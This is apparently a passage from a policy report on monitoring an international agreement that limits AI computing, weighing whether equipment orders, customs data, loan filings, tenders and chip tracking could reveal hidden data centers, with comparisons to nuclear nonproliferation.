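These chips are slower for work that constantly reads data from memory. The 950PR's memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the older 910C's. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which needs a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory. Training large models also needs a lot of calculation, so a government hiding a training site might accept the slower memory.

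*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions large HBM capacity as one way to recognize current AI chips, but its limit on undeclared clusters applies regardless of memory type. Owners must declare a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Eleven 950PRs, with 128 gigabytes each, would exceed the memory limit, while it would take about 32 to exceed the computing limit. The owner would therefore have to declare even a small cluster of 950PRs. LPDDR shipments would be little help in finding an undeclared one, however, because phone makers buy the same kind of memory in enormous quantities.

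## How large must a hidden facility be for its purchases to stand out?

An agreement could require owners to declare a cluster of 16 H100s, but no supplier would notice the equipment purchases for a cluster that small. It needs perhaps one network switch and no generator or transformer of its own. Whether order books could reveal a larger site depends on how much equipment the site needs and how much of the same equipment lawful buyers are ordering.

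### 150 MW in a boom and after a cut

The research firm Sightline Climate tracks announced data centers larger than 50 MW. It counted at least 16 GW due to open worldwide in 2026, in roughly 140 projects, according to Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026). Its count for the United States was about 12 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025.

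This table gives the size of a hidden site as a percentage of those totals, before and after an agreement cuts legal construction by 90 percent.

| Legal construction in one year | 100,000 H100-equivalents (150 MW) | 10,000 (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in the US for 2026: 12 GW | 1.25% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| Planned worldwide for 2026: 16 GW | 0.94% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| Opened worldwide in 2025: 6 GW | 2.5% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
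| US plans after the cut: 1.2 GW | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| World plans after the cut: 1.6 GW | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| World openings after the cut: 0.6 GW | 25% | 1.7% | 0.17% |

The power figures for the two smaller sites are round numbers from Koopmanschap and Barten. At the reference facility's 1.5 kW per chip, those sites would draw 15 MW and 1.5 MW.

In a boom, orders for the 150 MW reference facility would look much like any other developer's, because Sightline's 140 projects average about 114 MW. Some lawful projects are also hard to explain from public records. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 140 had not disclosed how they would get their power. If the cut left 14 projects of the same average size, inspectors could visit all of them, and a fifteenth set of orders would be hard to overlook.

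The tenfold increase applies only to equipment that only data centers buy, such as most coolant distribution units. If data centers buy 20 percent of a country's large transformers, cutting data-center construction by 90 percent removes 18 percent of transformer orders, so a hidden order's share of the remainder rises by only about 22 percent (1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

### How reliable are the market totals?

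Many announced data centers will open late or not at all. Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang 2026) forecasts that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned for 2026 will not open by the end of that year. That would leave 8 to 11 GW worldwide, and the reference facility would equal 1.3 to 1.9 percent of it.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's count is far too low, probably because it covers only large, publicly announced projects. They say the two largest cloud companies alone are building more for themselves than the total of about 5 GW that Sightline counted as under construction. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, so they have a commercial reason to criticize Sightline's.

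An independent forecast suggests they may be right about the direction of the error. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers' demand for utility power in 2026 to rise by 27.7 percent in Virginia, to 16.6 GW, and by 35.9 percent in Texas, to 13.5 GW. Each increase is about 3.6 GW, so the two states together would add more than Sightline counted worldwide in 2025. The forecast may include existing sites that are filling up with equipment, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

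For procurement tracking, the best comparison is with projects that have ordered equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe announced projects with no financing, grid studies or equipment orders, and these do nothing to hide a facility's purchases in a manufacturer's order book. The 150 MW reference facility equals 3 percent of the 5 GW that Sightline counted as under construction, or 1 percent if the true figure is three times as high. Two professional trackers disagree by many times 150 MW, so nobody could find the site by subtracting one public total from another.

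The equipment's destination may matter more than the world total. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. Ninety large coolant distribution units shipped to one of these countries would have far fewer possible lawful customers than the same shipment to Texas.

### What smaller sites order

Applying the same sizing assumptions to the smaller sites gives these orders, without spares except where noted:

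| Equipment | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA transformers, including one spare | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 MVA transformers | 79 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 MW diesel generators, with a 20% reserve | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.35 MW coolant distribution units | 89 | 6 | 1 |
| 128-port switches | 3,900 | about 390 | 24 |

An order for a large transformer, placed years ahead, is the most useful early signal, but it is also the first to disappear as facilities get smaller. A 10 MW site can normally connect to the local medium-voltage network without one. Its six small transformers and four generators could belong to a hospital, and only the switches and liquid-cooling equipment still suggest dense computing. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a single dealer might supply all the power and cooling equipment from stock.

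Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about detection in general, mostly from evidence about satellites. They expect outsiders to find most sites of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, with detection dropping sharply below that size. They think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult.

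The 10,000 figure comes from one open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection rate could drop anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might find smaller sites.

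Inspectors would also have more innocent sites to rule out when looking for smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. These figures count only buildings that someone has identified as data centers. Millions of ordinary businesses have a load of around 0.1 MW, so at that size inspectors would also have to distinguish a hidden cluster from supermarkets and small factories.

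Proposed agreements differ widely in how small a cluster they would restrict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit those faster than 10²⁰. At an H100's 8-bit rate, those limits equal about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. Licensing would begin at a hundredth of each limit, or about 50 and 500 H100s. Equipment orders might therefore help enforce Aguirre's prohibition, but they would do little to reveal an unlicensed cluster under either proposal.

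### Should inspectors track chips instead?

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should concentrate on chips because a government can divide them among sites too small to find. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. With low-bandwidth training, 20 such clusters could train a model together. In their example, they assume this would cost 30 percent more than using one site, which they think a government could easily afford.

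Dividing the reference facility this way would mean the builder didn't need to order large transformers. The builder might not need much other heavy equipment either, because hundreds of existing data centers have enough power to host a 5,000-chip cluster, according to Scher and Thiergart. But inspectors would have 20 chances to notice a site, and once they noticed one, they could look for the others. If they have an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each site, they have an 18 percent chance of noticing at least one. At 5 percent per site, that chance rises to 64 percent.

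As chips become more efficient, smaller sites can do the same amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, the power needed to match the reference facility's computing capacity would fall from 150 MW to 59 MW after two years and 14 MW after five. These reductions require new chips, so they do not help a builder who has only a hidden stock of H100s.

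Better algorithms reduce the power needed for training, even on old chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. With better chips as well, the power needed would fall by a factor of 4.8 a year, from 150 MW to about 6.5 MW in two years. An agreement that restricted AI research or chip production would presumably slow this decline. If it didn't, an inspectorate that could reliably find 150 MW sites when the agreement began might soon need to find much smaller ones.

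Scher and Thiergart give two other reasons to prefer tracking chips. Most data centers contain no AI chips, and inspecting every medium-sized one would mean asking to enter buildings that run classified government networks. Chip production, by contrast, takes place in fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

The main reason to track equipment as well as chips is that many chips may already be missing from the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and enough for six reference facilities.

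Epoch AI estimated the amount of AI compute smuggled into China in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. That gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results support each other, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. For the first method, Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

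One of the largest alleged cases resembles a failed material balance. The cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not prove that the chips went to China, but it means that sales records alone could not locate them.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden compute. Chinese companies may run many of them in ordinary data centers, and China could declare those chips if it joined an agreement. Tracking new chips from the factory would not find any smuggled chips that China left undeclared, but equipment records might. Suppose chip tracking misses a hidden project 30 percent of the time and equipment tracking misses it half the time. If the two fail independently, both miss it 15 percent of the time. If the project is instead split into 20 clusters, each with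 a 1 percent chance of discovery through equipment records, both miss it about 25 percent of the time. So equipment records add much less protection against small clusters, and less still if one government can falsify both sets of records.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both data-center construction and chips. They expect chip tracking to be more reliable, and the purchases in the table above support that for sites of 10 MW or less.

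### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, includes a much larger hidden project, a covert Chinese one with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in use for AI research and development. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a strategy the group recommends but does not predict.

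The covert project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's computing capacity and about a two-hundredth as much as lawful AI research. The group expects it to advance slowly for this reason. However, it would still be five times the size of the reference facility, and its purchases would depend heavily on which chips it had:

| | Chips as efficient as those projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028 | H100s |
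|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 220 MW | 750 MW |
| 100 MVA transformers, including one spare | 4 | 9 |
| 2.5 MVA transformers | 116 | 395 |
| 3 MW diesel generators, with a 20% reserve | 88 | 300 |
| 1.35 MW coolant distribution units | 131 | 445, or none with air cooling |

These estimates cover purchases for a single site and come from the reference facility's assumptions, not from the AI Futures Project. Each order would be large enough for a supplier to remember. But Plan A relies mainly on slowing algorithmic progress and lets the legal supply of computing capacity keep growing, so the covert project could hide its orders among many lawful ones. If the world had installed half of its 200 million H100-equivalents in the preceding year, the covert project would equal 0.5 percent of that year's additions. If construction were 90 percent lower, it would equal 5 percent.

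One commenter on the scenario prefers a version that heavily restricts the supply of computing capacity instead, which would make the covert project's purchases easier to find. Another objects that no limit on large data centers will be enough if researchers discover an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. A dangerous project might then not have to buy anything unusual.

The timing of the covert project also affects which records inspectors need. The group's estimate of how much China could divert assumes that the project begins a year before the agreement. If the builder ordered large transformers at that point and waited 128 weeks for them, they would arrive about a year and a half into the agreement. Inspectors could find the order before delivery if the agreement covered unfilled orders placed before it took effect.

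The group acknowledges that the model is uncertain. Before allowing for the chance of detection, its median estimate of what China could divert is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the amount in the scenario. A member of the group thinks it very likely that someone would detect a covert project as large as the scenario's, but is less sure of this than of the group's claim that none would remain by 2040. That claim depends partly on better lie detectors and on ways to check AI systems without exposing their owners' secrets. Inspectors could not count on having either when the agreement began.

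## Who could see the orders?

The warning times for transformers, turbines and cooling equipment all assume that an inspector recognizes a suspicious order within 26 weeks. No inspector today has the access needed to do this. Manufacturers keep their order books private, and outsiders mostly see other signs of a purchase, such as a customs entry, a tender or a loan.

| Source | What it records | When an outsider could see it | Does it identify the final user? |
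|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier order books | Product, quantity, price, direct customer, delivery date | Immediately, if the supplier agrees or the law requires it | Sometimes; the customer may be a contractor or dealer |
| Customs statistics | Value and quantity of goods, by product code and country | One to two months after shipment | No |
| Commercial trade databases | Single shipments, with sender, recipient and description | Days to months after shipment | Sometimes; the recipient may be a freight company |
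| Public tenders and approvals | Planned project, location, sometimes the exact equipment | Often before the purchase | Usually |
| Company registries and loan filings | Owners, directors, equipment pledged as collateral | Weeks to a year or more after the purchase | Often the borrower, who may not be the user |
| Intelligence collection | Whatever an agency can intercept, photograph or learn from an informant | Unpredictable | Sometimes |

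Even someone with the order book may not learn who will use the equipment. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes records from Megaspeed, the cloud company some of whose processors Nvidia could not find. The records include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks of chips. The customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which was paying for computing power in overseas data centers. The records don't identify who would use that computing power or show that any hardware went to China.

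### Customs codes and mirror statistics

Customs agencies classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit product codes that nearly all trading countries use. The codes mostly describe the product itself and rarely its intended use.

| Item | Likely code | What else has the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 8504.23 | All oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 8535.29 | Other breakers for 72.5 kilovolts or more |
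| 3 MW diesel generator | 8502.13 | All diesel generators above 375 kVA |
| 800 Gbit/s transceiver | 8517.62 | Network switches, home Wi-Fi routers, smartwatches |
| Coolant distribution unit | Perhaps 8419.50 | Heat exchangers for dairies and chemical plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | 8542.32 | All other memory chips, including those for phones |

An analyst can follow a country's imports of large transformers fairly well, but not its imports of 800 Gbit/s transceivers, which are grouped with consumer electronics in trade data. A coolant distribution unit has no customs code of its own. Customs officers may classify it as a heat exchanger, a pump or a cooling machine, depending on what they consider its main function, and one that arrives inside a rack probably counts as computer equipment.

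Countries can add digits to the six-digit customs codes they share. The United States uses ten digits, and the extra ones separate large transformers by size. Members of an agreement could add digits for coolant distribution units and fast transceivers. That would be quicker than waiting for the World Customs Organization to revise the shared codes, which it does about every five years.

More precise codes would still depend on honest declarations. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that the company Shanghai Kezhan disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, a restricted Nvidia model, at a Shanghai data center. In May 2025 the same company received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia that the paperwork described as "storage chassis". If the shipment contained the 32 servers, each would have been worth about $344,000, which is a plausible price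 but doesn't prove that they were the same goods.

US customs releases the cargo lists of arriving ships, and several companies sell searchable copies. Importers can ask customs to withhold their names. The lists cover large transformers, which cross oceans by ship, but they leave out air cargo, which includes most transceivers and memory.

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. A government can delete a purchase from its own import figures but not from the exporter's. Suppose exporters report sending a country $400 million of large transformers in a year, and the country reports receiving $380 million. Import values normally include freight and insurance. If these add 6 percent, the country should have reported $424 million, so $44 million is missing. Three transformers for the reference facility, at the assumed $10 million each, would fit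 within that gap. But the gap could also come from a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, or from a dealer who reloaded the goods in a third country.

The larger weakness of customs data is that entries appear only when the goods move, and by then the lead time is nearly over. If the statistics come out six weeks after a transformer arrives, and matching them against known projects takes another 13 weeks, the warning time is 12 − 19 = −7 weeks. Customs data can help inspectors understand a site they already suspect, but will rarely provide the first warning.

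### Tenders, approvals and loan filings

Data-center approvals can become public before the equipment arrives. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that used investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 data-center projects. The companies hoped to install about 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, which the United States then barred Nvidia from selling to China.

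The documents gave specific locations and quantities. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 80,500 of the chips were for sites in a single county, Yiwu. At the reference facility's 1.5 kW per chip, those chips would draw about 120 MW. Nyocor, an energy company, planned 625 servers with eight chips each, starting with 250 servers.

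However, an approval shows only that a project was planned, and many plans fail. By June 2025, Bloomberg could confirm only that at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, and people who knew the black market doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Nvidia said that asking for chips online falls far short of building a working data center, and that it does not service restricted chips.

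The doubts about smuggling look weaker now, since Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025. This estimate makes the Xinjiang plans more credible but does not show that the chips arrived there. The approvals would have been most useful to an inspector as a list of places to check for transformers and cooling equipment.

Tenders usually identify who will use the equipment but not how it reaches them. Baptista, writing for Reuters in March 2026, used procurement data to show that four Chinese universities, two of them with links to China's military, had bought servers with restricted chips over the previous year. The data did not show how the servers had been obtained.

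The military-linked universities that left such purchases in public records were evading US export controls, and had little reason to hide the purchases from their own government. But if China had signed an agreement, officials hiding a site would have good reason to keep it out of the tender system. Like air permits for generators, tender records are therefore more likely to expose a company or a careless agency than a careful government.

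Loan filings can be more precise because the lender needs to know exactly what it could seize. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg reporters found a restricted rack of 72 chips at the same Shanghai data center. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The reporters entered a serial number from the bank's November 2026 filing into a public warranty database and got the model and the maker, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan. Gigabyte declined to say who had originally bought the rack, or when.

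The same project shows how incomplete this source is. Local media describe a site designed for as many as 800,000 servers, but the filings cover only equipment that somebody borrowed against, and a builder with government money may never need a loan. A second company's filing for a loan in late 2025 mentioned another restricted server there, but that information became public only a year later.

### How much have open sources found?

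Public researchers know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 percent, to their owners. They call these chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because other writers quote Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips by dividing the sellers' revenue among buyers, using financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may start running somewhere else weeks or months later. Epoch AI assigns computing capacity rented by an AI company to the cloud company that owns the chips.

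A small bookkeeping mistake can throw off such a count by more than the compute at a hidden site. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to how Oracle's chips were subtracted from the "Other" category. The error had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or ten reference facilities.

Locating the buildings has gone more slowly, though progress in the past year was fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper with a dataset of large clusters, covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the total by its own estimate. Epoch AI's coverage had reached 44 percent, with 86 sites, by September 2026 and was 45 percent in November. Much of the increase must come from more research,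 so the missing 55 percent is mainly capacity that nobody has looked for hard enough yet. But 55 percent of 20 million is 11 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors would have to account for nearly all of them to be confident that they did not include a site of 100,000.

Researchers can use open sources to follow a large Chinese site when its owner is not hiding it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power. Researchers dated the start of land clearing to October 2023, when there was an official ceremony, and first operation to June 2025. For a later building, they used a local government notice that the builder had filed for completion around September 23, 2026. They allowed three months to install the servers, so the notice gave about 13 weeks of warning.

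For China as a whole, even the total is uncertain. Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, added up every route by which Chinese companies obtain computing capacity:

| Source of capacity | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
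| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A single new fact can greatly change these numbers. When US prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro with smuggling, Zakaria's estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, an increase that would fill most of the reference facility.

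In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino started from demand and also reached 2.8 million. He estimated that China's AI services and training require at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment (558,000 / 0.20 = 2.79 million). Assuming 30 percent gives 1.9 million, and assuming 10 percent gives 5.6 million. Changing the assumption from 20 to 19 percent adds about 147,000, which is more than the whole reference facility.

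The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, so the match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck. Zakaria's total includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in other countries, while Corvino's method covers chips that China has bought. Without the rented capacity, Zakaria's figure is about 1.8 million, slightly below the bottom of Corvino's range.

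Official totals would not settle the question unless they came with definitions. A reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total, compared with about 14 percent on ChinaTalk's numbers. Most of the difference comes from what each counts. Epoch AI's figure left out rented capacity and smuggled chips, although Epoch AI later added smuggled chips to its data. The figure also left out chips from the smaller Chinese makers, which Zakaria puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or two reference facilities.

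### States that import equipment and states that make it

A country that imports its data-center equipment cannot control all the records of its purchases, because its suppliers keep copies abroad, where another government can demand them. A country that makes the equipment can instead order from its own companies and tell them to keep the orders secret. China is much closer to the second position than most countries, and the United States is somewhere in between.

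| Item | What China can supply | What China still imports | What the United States imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers and switchgear | Nearly everything; it also exports | Some specialized parts | About 80% of large transformers, mostly from South Korea, Mexico, Canada and Europe, and some from China |
| Gas turbines | Smaller models, and large ones partly under foreign licenses | Some large turbines and heat-resistant parts | Some turbines and parts from Europe and Japan |
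| Diesel generators and gas engines | Most sizes | Some large engines | Some large engines, mainly from Europe |
| Chillers and coolant distribution units | Nearly everything | Little | Parts and some complete units |
| Network switches | Complete switches, including Huawei's | US switch chips for some models | Many finished switches, which contractors assemble abroad |
| Optical transceivers | Most of the world's assembly | Fast lasers and signal processors | Most of them, largely from Chinese companies |
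| High-bandwidth memory | Small early volumes | Advanced memory, despite export controls | Nearly all of it, mostly inside finished accelerators |

These entries are approximate, especially for engines and turbines. Foreign companies also make generators, chillers and switchgear inside China, so equipment with a foreign brand is not always imported. The parent company may still have a copy of the order, although Chinese authorities could forbid the subsidiary to send one.

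Foreign records would therefore cover little of a hidden Chinese site's heavy equipment. They would mostly cover memory, lasers and signal processors, and would trace those parts only as far as a Chinese factory. China would also need more of the equipment that foreigners cannot see, since Huawei's chips use more power. The Horinger site's figures imply that 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 MW, 40 percent more than the reference facility.

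The transformers for a hidden American site would probably come from a foreign factory, and the transceivers from a company such as Innolight, so South Korean or Chinese officials might learn of the orders. The generators, chillers and switches could come from US companies. The US and China could each see part of the other's purchases, but the US government would see fewer of the large, early orders that give the longest warning.

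Orders from third countries are the easiest to see. If a government with no electrical industry ordered three large transformers and 89 coolant distribution units, every supplier would probably be abroad. A few cooperating governments could compile a full list of the orders from their own companies' records without asking the buyer for anything.

### What suppliers could have to report

An agreement could require manufacturers and dealers to report large orders. Each report would have to include the order date, the product and its capacity, the buyer, the delivery address and the delivery date. Suppliers would have to update the report if the buyer or destination changed.

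Faster reporting helps most with equipment that arrives quickly. Suppose monthly reports and a register of declared projects cut the recognition delay from 26 weeks to 9. The warning time for a transformer with a 128-week lead time rises from 114 weeks to 131, which makes little practical difference. For a coolant distribution unit with a 12-week lead time, it rises from −2 weeks to 15.

End-use statements would require the buyer to declare in writing where the equipment is going and what it is for. Dishonest buyers would sign false statements, but these would still provide a specific claim to check and make the buyer legally responsible for it. Dealers would need to collect a new statement at each resale, or the record would end with the first buyer.

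A serial-number register would link those statements to individual machines. In the Shanghai case, outsiders could look up the rack's maker and model but not its buyer. A register that also listed the buyer and installation site would have given them the information that Gigabyte refused to provide. Some items would take much more work to register than others. The reference facility has three large transformers, 60 backup generators and perhaps 89 coolant distribution units, but up to 600,000 transceivers, which nobody is likely to register one by one.

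Inspectors would then need to test the records. Suppose a factory ships 200 large transformers in a year and sends three to a hidden site under false addresses. If inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen addresses out of the 200, they have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one transformer missing. With 60 visits, the chance is 66 percent.

Visits cannot reveal a sale that the factory left out of its reports. To find one, inspectors would have to compare the reports with other records, such as payments and purchases of electrical steel. The log of the high-voltage test hall is especially promising, because every large transformer is tested there before shipment. If a factory tested 203 transformers and reported 200 sales, the other three should still be in its yard.

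Rented computing capacity needs a separate rule because the customer buys no equipment. Zakaria asks the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers, a requirement the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing capacity serves companies based in China, and none would tell him.

### Secrecy and the incentives of suppliers

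Companies have legitimate reasons for refusing to share their order books. An order book shows how fast and where each customer is expanding, and at what price. A leak could help a competitor, and many supply contracts forbid disclosure. Governments would also object, because the same records cover military bases and intelligence agencies.

As a compromise, suppliers could report to their own government, which would match orders against declared projects and pass only the unexplained ones to the treaty's inspectors. If it matched 950 orders out of 1,000, the inspectors would see 50. This keeps most customers' orders from the inspectors, and it works well when a company is hiding a site from its government. But a government that is hiding the site itself would falsely match the order to a real project, so inspectors would need at least the right to check a random sample of the 950 matched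 orders.

Suppliers also have little to gain from scrutinizing their customers. IBTimes UK reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a customer within four days, and that Megaspeed became its largest customer in Southeast Asia. A manufacturer that reports a profitable buyer may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't. Suppliers are more tempted to stay quiet when the market is weak, as it would be if an agreement cut construction.

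Penalties can change this calculation. In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and Apex on a trade blacklist, which gives their suppliers reason to be more careful about the next customer. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says it never diverted chips illegally. An agreement could also protect suppliers that report honestly from lawsuits by their customers, and pay rewards to employees who come forward.

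Banks and insurers may be more dependable sources than manufacturers, since they lose money if the equipment isn't where the borrower claims. The Shanghai bank recorded a serial number to protect its loan. An agreement could require lenders to report collateral above a certain capacity, although this wouldn't cover equipment that a treasury pays for in cash.

### Watching without permission

None of these duties will reveal much if a government makes its own equipment and falsifies its suppliers' reports. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, therefore recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing capacity without the other country's cooperation. Its list includes intercepted communications, human informants, satellite images, infrared sensing, and intelligence and accounting on the chip supply chain. It compares such monitoring to the way US agencies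 track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

There are two reasons for the recommendation. First, devices that check how a declared data center uses its chips don't help if the real work happens in an undeclared one. Second, governments might want an agreement before those devices are ready, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking.

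The Institute's list includes chips but not transformers or cooling equipment, though the same methods would extend to them fairly easily. An agency that can read a construction company's email can read its equipment orders, and a transformer factory's shipping office is probably easier to penetrate than a secret computing project. Domestic production makes this only somewhat harder, because the factory still employs hundreds of people who know nothing about the project and have no special reason to keep its orders secret.

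But intelligence is harder to use than a supplier's report. Other governments cannot check it, and the agency may refuse to reveal how it learned of an order, especially if the source still works at the factory. The agency could instead give inspectors an address and let them look for evidence they can show openly, such as a satellite image of the substation or a serial number on the transformer.

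## How well has procurement tracking worked against secret weapons programs?

Governments have tracked foreign purchases for decades to detect secret nuclear weapons programs, with mixed results. The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the uranium or plutonium. One common route is to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed in cylinders (rotors) to separate the lighter atoms a bomb needs. A plant uses thousands of centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, rearranged, bomb material, so an inspector who sees an order for parts still has to work out what the parts are for.

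### Control lists and suspicious inquiries

The basic tool is a list of goods that companies may export only with a license. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement that had 45 member states in 2009, keeps one list for goods made for nuclear use and another for dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Tarvainen (2009), then head of the IAEA's trade analysis unit, explains in *Unfair Trade* that members tell one another when they refuse an export, so that the buyer can't just try the next country. At the time, the IAEA did not regularly receive this information.

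A buyer can get around an export control list by ordering something slightly less capable than the listed item. Catch-all controls are meant to close this gap by requiring a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that it is for a weapons program. A catch-all rule might suit chillers and generators better than a list would, because licensing every chiller would give officials too many applications to handle. But it won't stop a sale if the seller believes the buyer's cover story.

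Suppliers often hear from a secret program before they sell it anything. In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to pass on export refusals and inquiries their companies had turned down. It had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007. Marinova (2014) reports that several states were giving the agency complete details of inquiries to specialist suppliers. If a builder asks for quotes ten weeks before ordering a transformer and the supplier reports the request at once, the inspector learns of the plan ten weeks before the order. But these reports are voluntary. The IAEA's staff once proposed that the agency's board ask all member states for them, but the committee considering the idea could not agree on a recommendation.

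The IAEA also searches trade records itself, through a unit it created in November 2004. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes how analysts compare a country's declarations with national statistics and the United Nations' Comtrade database. They check quantities, dates, and the names and addresses of sellers and recipients. They follow uranium and reactor parts regularly, but look at lasers, carbon fiber and other dual-use goods case by case. Customs codes for these dual-use goods are as broad as those for optical transceivers, so the analysts use software that matches each item of interest to the codes it could fall under. If they find an inconsistency, the IAEA can question the government or send inspectors.

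It is hard to find published figures on how often procurement tracking detects real violations or raises false alarms. *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (2018) credits trade analysis with strengthening inspections for more than a decade, but this is a general judgment, not a measured success rate. Individual cases provide better evidence.

### Iraq's imports before 1991

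Iraq began a formal enrichment program soon after its war with Iran started in 1980. By 1990 it had built four centrifuges, two of them with imported carbon-fiber rotors. German engineers had secretly supplied documents and help, and Iraq had also imported 500 tons of aluminum shafts before the UN imposed sanctions that year.

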